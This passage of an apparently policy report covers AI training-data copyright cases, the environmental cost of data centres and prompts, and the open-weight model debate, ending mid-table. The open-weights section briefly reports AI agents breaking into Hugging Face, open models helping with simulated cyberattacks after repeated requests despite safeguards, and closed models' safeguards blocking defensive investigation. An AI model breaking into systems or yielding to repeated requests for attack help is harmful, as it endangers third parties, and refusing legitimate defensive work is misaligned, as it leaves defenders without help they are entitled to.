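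Restricting the data also has a drawback, because a language without open data may stay absent from the large companies' products, which most people use. Young speakers might then switch to English when they talk to their phones. African legal scholars have drafted a licence to try to avoid this conflict. It lets people in developing countries use the data freely but requires companies elsewhere to give something in return. The licence will work only if someone can detect and sue a company that ignores it, which few small communities can afford to do.

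### Text that its owners have closed

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the programs they do not want on their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for common AI training datasets. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, owners fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a large dataset, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

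The file is a request that crawlers can ignore, so some owners use technical blocks or paywalls, which may also keep out archivists and academic researchers. But owners have good reasons to close their sites. If a chatbot summarises a newspaper article, fewer people visit the page, and the newspaper loses income that pays for its reporting.

The ministers in Seoul left open whether developers may train on protected works without permission, so courts are now deciding it case by case.

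| Case | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (California) | June 2025; settlement approved July 2026 | Training on books was fair use; keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta (California) | June 2025 | Fair use, on the evidence that these authors presented |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS (US appeals court) | September 2026 | Training a competing legal search tool was not fair use |
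| Like Company v. Google (EU) | November 2026, adviser's opinion | Training generally allowed unless owners opt out; chatbot answers may infringe |

### What the American judges disagree about

*Fair use* is an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors. The two that have mostly decided the AI cases are whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

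In the Anthropic case, the judge called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads books and later writes something new. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), Anthropic lost on the pirated copies because it kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it would train on them. The company settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works.

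Meta won its case two days after the Anthropic ruling, but the judge warned that AI could flood the market with competing texts and that authors with better evidence of this might win. The comparison between AI and a human reader is weakest on this point, because no person can write thousands of books a day.

ROSS, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS trained a search tool on material made from thousands of Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. The judges found that the tool served much the same purpose as Westlaw, and that ROSS could have used the decisions themselves, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* points out that the judges expressly distinguished generative AI from ROSS's tool, which only found existing passages and wrote nothing new.

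The ruling could still affect chatbots because the appeals court counted the licence fees that Thomson Reuters could have earned from AI developers as a loss. The judge in Meta's case had rejected a similar argument. The argument is somewhat circular, since owners lose fees only if developers need permission, which is what the court has to decide. But each new licensing deal is further evidence that a market exists. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) predicts that lawyers in other AI cases will cite the court's treatment of lost fees. The largest of those cases, against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still pending in November 2026.

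### Europe's opt-out

EU copyright law has an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that developers need lawful access to a work and that its owner must not have reserved the right to such use. Much therefore depends on whether the owner objected in time and in the right form, while in America the first question is whether training is fair use.

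Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, applied this to a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's chatbot Gemini. He thought the exception generally covers training. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he was stricter about answers that the chatbot bases on articles it has just retrieved. Google may infringe the publisher's rights if Gemini bypasses a paywall, or if an answer reuses the wording so recognisably that nobody needs to read the original. Anyone may still use the facts in an article. The court usually follows such opinions but does not have to.

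For a newspaper, the rule on chatbot answers may matter more than the rule on training. This morning's news isn't in the training data of a model trained last year, so a chatbot has to fetch it from someone who reported it.

### Exceptions or paid licences?

Developers want broad exceptions. Google told Reuters that these are vital for Europe's competitiveness, that Gemini learns patterns of language instead of copying, and that publishers can opt out (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). Developers can also argue that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, and that licences would favour the richest companies.

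Authors and publishers reply that an opt-out makes them do work that developers should do. Many did not know about AI training when developers collected their texts, and removing a text from a finished model is difficult. Publishers also depend on Google for readers, so refusing its AI services access to their articles is risky if that makes the articles harder to find. Villalobos and colleagues, who mainly studied how much text exists, also wrote that there are strong arguments for compensating its creators.

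Some developers already pay for data. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year to Reddit, a discussion site whose users wrote its posts without pay. Such deals go to owners with large archives and good lawyers. A freelance journalist or the author of a small blog is unlikely to get one.

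Developers cannot license all their training data at the price of the Anthropic settlement, $3,000 per book. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training set would cost roughly $360 billion at that price. The settlement price is too high for most web pages, and it came from a piracy dispute rather than a free negotiation. Paid licences are more practical for books, news and specialist archives than for the web as a whole.

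Governments could also help set the price. Italy's communications regulator can decide what online platforms owe publishers for using their articles. Meta challenged this power, but in May 2026 the EU's highest court found that EU law allows fair compensation as long as the payment is for permission to use the articles, according to *Meta loses EU court fight over payments to news publishers* (Foo, 2026). The case concerned short extracts on platforms, not AI training. A similar system for training would spare small publishers a negotiation they would probably lose, though a regulator could easily set the price too high or too low.

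### Who can find out what a model was trained on?

An opt-out or a licence does little for copyright owners who cannot tell whether developers respect it. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, but they need not publish it. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, a large developer lists its main sources and the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, by amount of content. A novelist cannot learn from the summary whether a particular book was in the training data.

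In the Hungarian case, Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) objects that publishers lack the information needed to produce such evidence, and demands a way to trace and verify how AI services use their work.

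Developers answer that their choice of data is a trade secret, and that a full list would help competitors copy it. This is a fair objection to publishing everything, but a weaker one to a search tool that lets authors check whether their works are in the data, or to a confidential inspection by a regulator.

More disclosure would also help people who have no copyright to defend. Speakers of Hausa or Quechua could see how much of their language a developer had collected before deciding whether to offer more. Forecasters could check how fast training sets are growing. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their data because OpenAI had not published the size of its training set, and they could only guess from the model's training compute that it was about 13 trillion tokens.

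## The environmental cost of AI: what is measured and what is asked

Developers publish little about the electricity their models use, so outsiders have to estimate it, as they do with the size of training sets. The estimates are fairly good for the world's data centres as a whole, because manufacturers know how many servers they ship, but much worse for a single model or a single answer.

The environmental cost of AI has four parts. The first is *electricity*, which runs the chips and the equipment that cools them. A 10-watt light bulb uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. The electricity use of industries and countries is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a trillion watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of use, and a data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.8 TWh.

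*Emissions*, mainly carbon dioxide, come from the power stations that supply the data centres and from the factories that make the hardware. The amount depends heavily on location, since running a chip causes far more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on one with mostly nuclear or hydroelectric power.

Many data centres use water for cooling, and power stations and chip factories need it too. Some of this water evaporates and the rest flows back to a river or sewer, so a site may consume only part of the water it takes in.

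*Minerals and waste* matter because servers contain copper, gold and many rarer metals and are replaced after a few years. Wang and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study that generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. The world discarded 62 million tonnes in 2022 alone, so AI's share is small but growing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks the environmental impacts of AI fall disproportionately on the Global South, and that researchers have paid too little attention to the politics of mineral supply.

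### Why estimates differ

People who disagree about AI's environmental cost are often counting different things: some count only training, and others count use. At the New Delhi summit, a UNESCO official said that training a single large model can take over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026). Researchers estimate about that much for GPT-3, a model from 2020. A data centre that draws 150 megawatts for 100 days, which is realistic for training a frontier model today, uses 360 times the official's figure. Even so, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report by Spencer and Singh for the International Energy Agency (IEA), explains that use now takes more electricity than training.

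It also matters whether an estimate covers manufacturing the hardware or only running it. Where electricity is clean, manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions, and further cuts have to come from making fewer chips or using them longer.

The most technical dispute is whether to calculate a data centre's emissions from the grid's average electricity or from the extra electricity generated to supply it. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear plants and half from gas plants. The gas plants emit about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the nuclear plants almost none, so the average is about 0.2. By that measure, a new data centre that uses 1 TWh a year causes about 200,000 tonnes of emissions a year. But if the nuclear plants are already running at full power, all the extra electricity comes from gas, and emissions rise by about 400,000 tonnes. The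 data centre's owner may still report zero emissions if it contracts for 1 TWh from an existing wind farm.

A contract that pays for a new wind farm adds clean power to the grid. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate deals for renewable power in 2025, according to Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*. How much these deals help depends on how many of the wind and solar farms investors would have built anyway, which is hard to establish.

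Data centres also handle e-mail, films, bank payments and shopping, though many headlines treat them all as AI. Data centres that specialise in AI still use less than a third of the total. The division isn't exact, because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA bases its estimates on server shipments and computer industry projections. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the report by Spencer and Singh. In November 2026, the agency raised its projection for 2030 from 950 to 1,000 TWh, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

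| | 2025 | 2030 (projection) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 to 1,000 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| Data centres' share of the world's electricity | slightly over 1.5% | about 3% |

(The AI-focused figure for 2030 belongs to the lower projection, and the one for 2025 follows from the IEA's finding that the amount will roughly triple.)

Electricity use grew by 17% in data centres in 2025, by 50% in AI-focused data centres and by about 3% worldwide. But Spencer and Singh expect data centres to account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity use by 2030. Most of the rest will come from uses such as industry, electric cars and air conditioning. In the United States, data centres' share is about half, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), and the government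 has pushed to keep old coal plants open to meet the demand.

These projections could be wrong in either direction. Shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how fast companies can build data centres before 2030, and investors may lose patience with the cost. After 2030 the shortages should ease, and AI agents could push electricity use well above the central projection. Past forecasts of data centres' electricity use have often been too high, usually because forecasters underestimated gains in efficiency. The IEA avoids part of that problem in the short run by counting machines that factories can make.

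The IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, more slowly than their electricity use, because the supply will become somewhat cleaner. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that by 2030 AI data centres in the United States will get about 60% of their electricity from gas, and those in China about half from coal. In the European Union, renewables will supply nearly 70% of data centres' electricity. In its earlier report, the IEA projected that emissions would reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the world's electricity-sector emissions by then.

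American developers plan about 180 GW of new gas plants for data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. They will probably build only a fraction of these, because manufacturers cannot supply enough turbines. The IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants at data centres worldwide by 2030. But a gas plant can run for decades, so even a short AI boom could cause emissions long after it ends.

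### What one prompt uses

Three developers published figures for a single request in 2025. They counted such different things that nobody can rank the companies by them.

| Developer and request | Electricity | Emissions | Water | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 ml | Training, images and video, water at power stations |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | – | about 0.3 ml | No published method, so the omissions are unknown |
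| Mistral, an answer of about one page | – | 1.14 g | 45 ml | Training, the user's own device |

Google explained its method in the most detail. Its figure includes the energy used by idle machines kept ready for busy periods, ordinary processors and memory, and cooling. The figure would have been 0.10 Wh if Google had counted only the AI chips while they were working, as many outside researchers do. Google subtracted its clean power purchases when calculating its emissions, so its emissions figure is lower than one based on the average for the grids it uses. OpenAI's figure comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

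Mistral reported over 170 times as much water use for one answer as Google did for one prompt, and 38 times the emissions. This almost certainly doesn't mean Mistral is 170 times more wasteful, because it counted the water that power stations and hardware factories consume, while Google counted only what evaporates at its data centres. Mistral's figure is also for a full page of text, and many prompts get a shorter answer.

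Mistral's study is the most complete that any developer has published. The company worked with Carbone 4, a consultancy, and ADEME, the French environment agency, to assess its model Mistral Large 2 from the manufacture of the servers to the answers users received. By January 2025, training and using the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, roughly what 4,400 American cars emit in a year, and consumed 281 million litres of water. Running the servers caused most of the emissions. Manufacturing them caused only about 11% of the emissions but 61% of the mineral depletion, so a company that reports only its electricity use leaves out most of its effect on mineral resources.

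Mistral admits that its study is a first approximation, partly because chip makers publish so little about their factories. The model it studied was also much smaller than the largest models of the time, and agents have since changed how people use AI.

### From one prompt to a year of prompts

ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.3 Wh each, that comes to

2.5 billion × 0.3 Wh = 750 million Wh, or 750 megawatt-hours, a day.

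Over 365 days this is about 274,000 megawatt-hours. All data centres together used about 1,800 times as much in 2025. Someone who wants to reduce their own environmental impact can ignore ordinary text prompts, since a hundred of them use about as much electricity as that 10-watt bulb does in three hours.

This result is weak evidence of AI's total consumption, though some people use it to dismiss the whole subject. Spencer and Singh used more generous assumptions, 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, and still got less than 1% of data centres' electricity use. They conclude that most of the planned capacity must be for other uses, such as training, video, agents or business uses that public figures do not cover. None of the companies that published a figure per prompt has explained how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

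Averages and medians also hide the heaviest requests. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 50 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.74 Wh and that one prompt uses about two thirds of the electricity.

Requests of that size are realistic. In Spencer and Singh's comparison, a medium-sized model used about 0.05 Wh to write a short text, while an agent that reasoned step by step used about 50 Wh for one task, a thousand times as much. They assumed the agent called the model only four to six times. If all 2.5 billion daily prompts were such tasks, they would use 46 TWh a year instead of 0.27 TWh. That is almost a tenth of the electricity all data centres used in 2025.

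Some agents now work for hours and make hundreds of calls. An agent that kept a one-kilowatt server busy for eight hours would use 8,000 Wh, as much as 27,000 ordinary prompts. Several users often share a server, however, so one agent's share may be much smaller. The number of prompts is not a useful unit for such agents, because one prompt can produce a sentence or a day's work. It would be fairer to compare an agent's electricity use with what a person would have used for the same job, including the office and computer, but the comparison would also have to consider whether anyone would have done the job without AI.

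### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

Electricity use per task has fallen quickly. Google reported a 33-fold reduction for its median prompt in the 12 months to May 2025, and the IEA estimates that the general decline is tenfold or more a year. Developers use smaller models for easy requests, process many requests together and activate only part of a large model for each word. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said in New Delhi that the active part can be as little as 5%. Chips have also become more efficient, with calculations per watt rising 30% to 40% a year over the past decade.

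Total electricity use has still grown. One possible reason is *rebound*, in which people respond to a cheaper service by using more of it. If a developer halves the electricity per task and people then do 50% more tasks, total use falls by a quarter instead of half. If they do 150% more tasks, total use rises by a quarter. Economists call this second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described in 1865 how better steam engines had increased Britain's demand for coal.

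If AI-focused data centres needed a tenth as much electricity per task in 2025 as in 2024 but used 50% more in total, they completed about 15 times as many tasks. Rebound did not cause all of that growth. People also used AI more because models became better, employers bought subscriptions and software companies added AI to products without asking users. To measure rebound, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI if each task had stayed as expensive. The UN Panel is therefore right to say only that rebound effects "may offset efficiency gains".

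Efficiency is still worth pursuing, because the same amount of work would otherwise need far more power stations and because it makes AI more affordable for people on weak grids. But a government that wants lower total emissions cannot rely on efficiency alone while use is growing this fast.

### When a data centre moves to the region

Worldwide averages understate the effect of large data centres on the places where they cluster. Companies build where there are fast cables, customers and tax breaks, and often next to existing data centres. In some states and regions, data centres already use 20% to 30% of the electricity, according to Spencer and Singh. In the Canadian province of Alberta, companies asked to connect data centres with a total demand of 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

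Companies will build less than such requests suggest, because developers often apply in several places and later choose one. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Grid operators still have to prepare for some of these projects without knowing which ones will be built.

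The clearest case of higher bills is in the eastern United States, where the grid operator PJM serves about 67 million people, including those in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a later year. Every successful bidder gets the same price, so when supply is tight, customers pay more for all the capacity, not only the part new data centres need. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year.

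PJM's independent monitor repeated the calculation without existing and expected data centres and found that they had added $9.3 billion, or 63% of the total. That is about $140 for each resident, although businesses pay part of it. The next two auctions closed at the maximum price PJM allows, and in the second PJM bought less capacity than it considers necessary for a reliable supply. Power station closures and new auction rules also raised prices, but they would have had a much smaller effect without data centres.

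Data centres do not necessarily raise bills outside PJM. A grid with spare power stations can spread its fixed costs over more customers, which lowers the price for each. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price rises between 2019 and 2024. Bills go up when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines. A data centre takes about two years to build, while a new transmission line can take ten.

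In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres worldwide were responsible for consuming about 560 billion litres of water a year, mostly at the power stations that supply them. That is well under 0.1% of the water humanity consumes. But a single large site can use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people, according to the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026). That can matter a great deal in a dry region. Operators can use cooling systems that evaporate almost no water, but these usually need more electricity.

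### Could AI save more than it uses?

Supporters of rapid expansion argue that AI will save more energy than it consumes, by making factories, buildings and power grids more efficient. For example, Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI mission, said in New Delhi that a project with the power ministry had reduced transmission and distribution losses by 10% to 15%.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (roughly 3,600 TWh) of energy by 2035. This is about 3% of what the world's final consumers use and more than three times what all data centres will use in 2030. In its 2025 report, the agency also calculated that AI could prevent 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, about four times its latest projection of data centre emissions that year.

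These figures describe what AI could save if companies and governments removed the obstacles. Most of those savings have not yet happened, although data centres are already using electricity. Energy companies told the IEA that their greatest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, and much equipment still has no digital connection. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that AI infrastructure is increasingly outpacing the reforms needed to support it.

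The estimate also leaves out much of what AI might do to the economy. Spencer and Singh calculate that if AI raises economic growth, the world's energy demand could be 1% to 4% higher in 2035. An increase in the middle of that range would cancel most of the 3% saving. AI can also help companies find and extract oil and gas more cheaply.

The comparison also groups together different kinds of AI. A program that adjusts the heating in an office is often small and specialised, and needs no frontier model. Its savings are a good reason to install it, but they do not justify the electricity used by a video generator or chatbot. A fair assessment would weigh the harms and benefits of each kind of AI separately. AI could plausibly save more energy than it uses, but nobody has shown that it does now.

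### What the summits asked for

Developers have become more efficient since the ministers in Seoul encouraged them to, but they already had a strong reason to do so because electricity and chips are among their largest costs. Mensch said in New Delhi that running an AI company was turning into running a utility. The ministers did not ask for published figures or set a target, so nobody can say whether a company has met the request.

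The French hosts made environmentally friendlier AI one of three main objectives for the Paris summit, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), although none of the summit's five official themes was about the environment. The most useful result was the IEA's Observatory on Energy, AI and Data Centres. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* reports that Fatih Birol, the agency's head, announced at the summit that it would launch on 10 April 2025. The IEA has since published regular estimates and tracked the largest AI data centres by satellite, and most of the global figures in this debate now come from the agency.

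The observatory cannot make companies supply data. According to Spencer and Singh, four large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, but the researchers had to work out Amazon's share from its water figures.

France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's telecommunications agency also launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI in Paris. Enlit World's *Global sustainable AI coalition launched* reported more than 100 partners soon after the launch, and a year later there were more than 220, including 15 countries. That growth is something of an achievement, since the United States had reportedly wanted the Paris statement to leave out the environment. However, the coalition's stated aim is to build a community that contributes to shared projects, and a company can join without promising to use less electricity. The coalition and standards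 bodies have published two versions of a plan for measuring AI's environmental impact consistently. If developers adopt common methods, comparisons such as the one between Google and Mistral will become possible.

*People, Planet, Progress*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site before the New Delhi summit, proposed that governments use the summit to reach an international agreement on the climate impact of AI computing. Governments reached no such agreement there, but they recognised voluntary guiding principles on efficient AI and took note of a playbook as "a reference resource", according to the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

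India and France led the group that wrote the playbook. Its authors think two things hold back AI's growth: a shortage of clean, reliable power, and the habit of building data centres where water and grid capacity are already scarce. They recommend different strategies for four kinds of country:

- *AI-Energy Accelerators* use demand from data centres to attract investment in clean power and grids.
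- *AI Scalers* make their models and data centres more efficient, because they have to work with the infrastructure they have.
- *Clean Power Players* have plenty of low-carbon electricity and sell computing to others.
- *AI Foundation Builders* start with small, suitable models and build up power and digital infrastructure over time.

This advice is sensible, particularly that a country should choose sites and plan its grid together. Kenya, where about 95% of electricity is already renewable according to its technology envoy, could try the third strategy if it can also serve its own population. But the playbook treats the environment mainly as a limit on AI's growth, and a country could follow it and still see its total emissions rise.

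France, India and UNESCO also started the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition to compress openly available models. The organisers run all entries on the same computers and rank them by accuracy and energy use. That makes the results easier to trust than companies' own figures, although the competition does not cover the largest closed models.

### Disclosure by law

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such requests into legal requirements. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their electricity and water use, their share of renewable power and the waste heat they reuse. The reports do not separate the electricity used for AI from that used for other computing. The European Commission publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential. In the first round, it received reports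 from little more than a third of the data centres it expected to hear from.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record how much energy a model used, or estimate it from the amount of computing. They must show this to the authorities on request but need not publish it. The form in the Commission's code of practice covers the electricity used in training. For running the model after training, it covers only the amount of computation, although this stage now accounts for most of the electricity. Developers of open-weight models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

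American developers face fewer duties. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use, saying the effects on businesses were unclear. In November 2026 a group of Democrats in Congress joined Republicans in advancing a bill that would limit environmental reviews for data centres and fossil fuel projects, Common Dreams reported.

Companies object that detailed figures would reveal to competitors how much computing they have and how they use it. This concern is reasonable for a single site or a new model, but regulators could publish a company's yearly totals for training and use without revealing much. Grid operators would also benefit, because they now have to plan power stations around requests for data centres that may never be built.

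### Who should pay for new power stations?

If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that never opens, or that closes after five years, the utility's other customers may have to pay for it. IEA analysts therefore suggest special tariffs that divide the cost of new power stations and grid lines fairly. They also suggest faster connections for data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

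Ohio has tried the first of these. Since July 2025, new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts from the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts. Some companies may have moved their projects to other states, but many of the requests were probably never serious.

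Some companies accept the principle. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres. A rich company can make such a promise more easily than a small competitor can. The promise also does not replace a tariff, because regulators need rules that apply to every company and that no company can withdraw.

A tariff of this kind protects other customers' bills but does not limit emissions, since a data centre could satisfy it by paying for its own gas plant. Irish regulators have tried to address both. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. Under rules from December 2025, a large new data centre must provide enough generation or storage to match its demand, and must eventually get 80% of its yearly electricity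 from additional renewable sources in Ireland. Existing wind farms do not count, so a company cannot meet the requirement by buying clean power that other customers were already using. But the generators on the site may burn gas, and developers have several years to reach the 80%, so emissions could rise in the meantime.

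## Where the demands conflict and where they coincide

Under Ireland's new rules, a data centre that builds its own gas plant eases the load on the grid but adds to emissions. Other demands on the summit agenda conflict in similar ways. The most heated dispute is about open-weight models, because publishing the weights shifts control of a model from its developer to poorer countries.

### Four degrees of openness

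A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps patients' records in the country, and no foreign company can cut off the service. But the developer cannot see who uses the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares four degrees of openness:

| Type of model | What is open | Control for others | Developer's power to limit misuse |
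|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | The most possible, but currently not enough |
| Open-weight | The final weights, so others can adapt the model but not reproduce it | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The weights and some of what went into them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development (rare) | The whole process | The most possible | Almost none |

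Developers who publish a model's weights lose nearly all their control over its misuse. Publishing the training data as well reduces that control only slightly further and lets others learn much more about the model. A government that accepts open weights therefore has good reason to ask for the data too, unless publishing it would violate copyright or privacy.

The distinction between open and closed models is less clear in practice. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes a spectrum that includes intermediate options, such as publishing weights under a restrictive licence. Such a licence won't stop criminals, though it may restrict legitimate users such as hospitals.

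Many governments already build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 19 adapted an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. The Panel mentions crop forecasts and medical imaging as uses in the Global South. Neither needs a model that can break into computer networks, so poorer countries could get much of what they want without any conflict. The conflict arises when the same general-purpose model can do these tasks and also break into networks.

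### How dangerous are the open models?

Leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested the models on 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Safeguards did little to prevent the models from attempting the tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few but complied after the testers repeated their requests.

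The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not cover biological weapons. The gap may have widened since. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers later found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to be the best open model at cyberattacks but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

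### Release, delay or restrict

Supporters of releasing model weights argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta and others also signed, adds that outside researchers can find faults in open models and that competition spreads the gains from AI. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are more dangerous than the models.

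One incident supports the argument about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Defenders need a model they can use for such work, though a developer could also give trusted defenders a less restricted closed model.

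One compromise is to publish weights later. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests that leading American developers release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would get an exemption from competition law that would let them cooperate on security.

Delay gives defenders time to fix software before criminals get an equally capable open model. It would help much less against a pandemic virus. Dario Amodei argues in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that biological defences take years to put in place, even in the best case.

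Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls the harmless ones a public good. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release, in which developers share a model more widely if they can show it is safe and withhold it if there is a credible threat of misuse.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But the case for testing first is strong where defences are slow, because nobody can undo a release. For a model far below the danger level, restrictions would hurt poorer countries a lot and prevent little harm. The weakness of mandatory testing, as Amodei acknowledges, is that it has to include every country with a capable developer.

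### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The American government has so far left open models alone. In August, White House officials told companies that the government's voluntary testing programme would not cover open models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Some officials had considered restricting such models. A month later, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

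A congressional report in November recommended that the United States build up its own open models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, agrees, but finds the report vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, so the share in the whole economy may be quite different.)

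China is considering more control over its most advanced AI models. President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and security, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. On 16 October, two ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranked among the world's top ten.

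China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public and offer automatic licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. They may therefore add little more than paperwork. If officials applied them strictly, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, which the rules would not cover, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. But they might no longer be able to download new models, which a country needs to do if it wants control over them.

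The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder because a country keeps the models it has downloaded, but these will become outdated, and the country will still rely on a foreign developer for newer ones.

### More compute and the power to run it

Open weights are of limited use to a country that has nowhere to run them. A rough estimate of the electricity needed to close the compute gap rests on four assumptions:

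- AI-focused data centres used 150 TWh in 2025.
- This electricity was divided like the compute in the largest clusters: 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere.
- New data centres would be as efficient and as busy as existing ones.
- Existing data centres would keep running as before.

AI then used about 320 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States, 16 in China and 2.3 elsewhere. Coal plants emit about 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 for gas plants. Bringing the 6.5 billion people outside the two countries up to either level would require:

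| Target | Extra electricity per year | Emissions if all from gas | Emissions if all from coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's level | 89 TWh | 36 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes |
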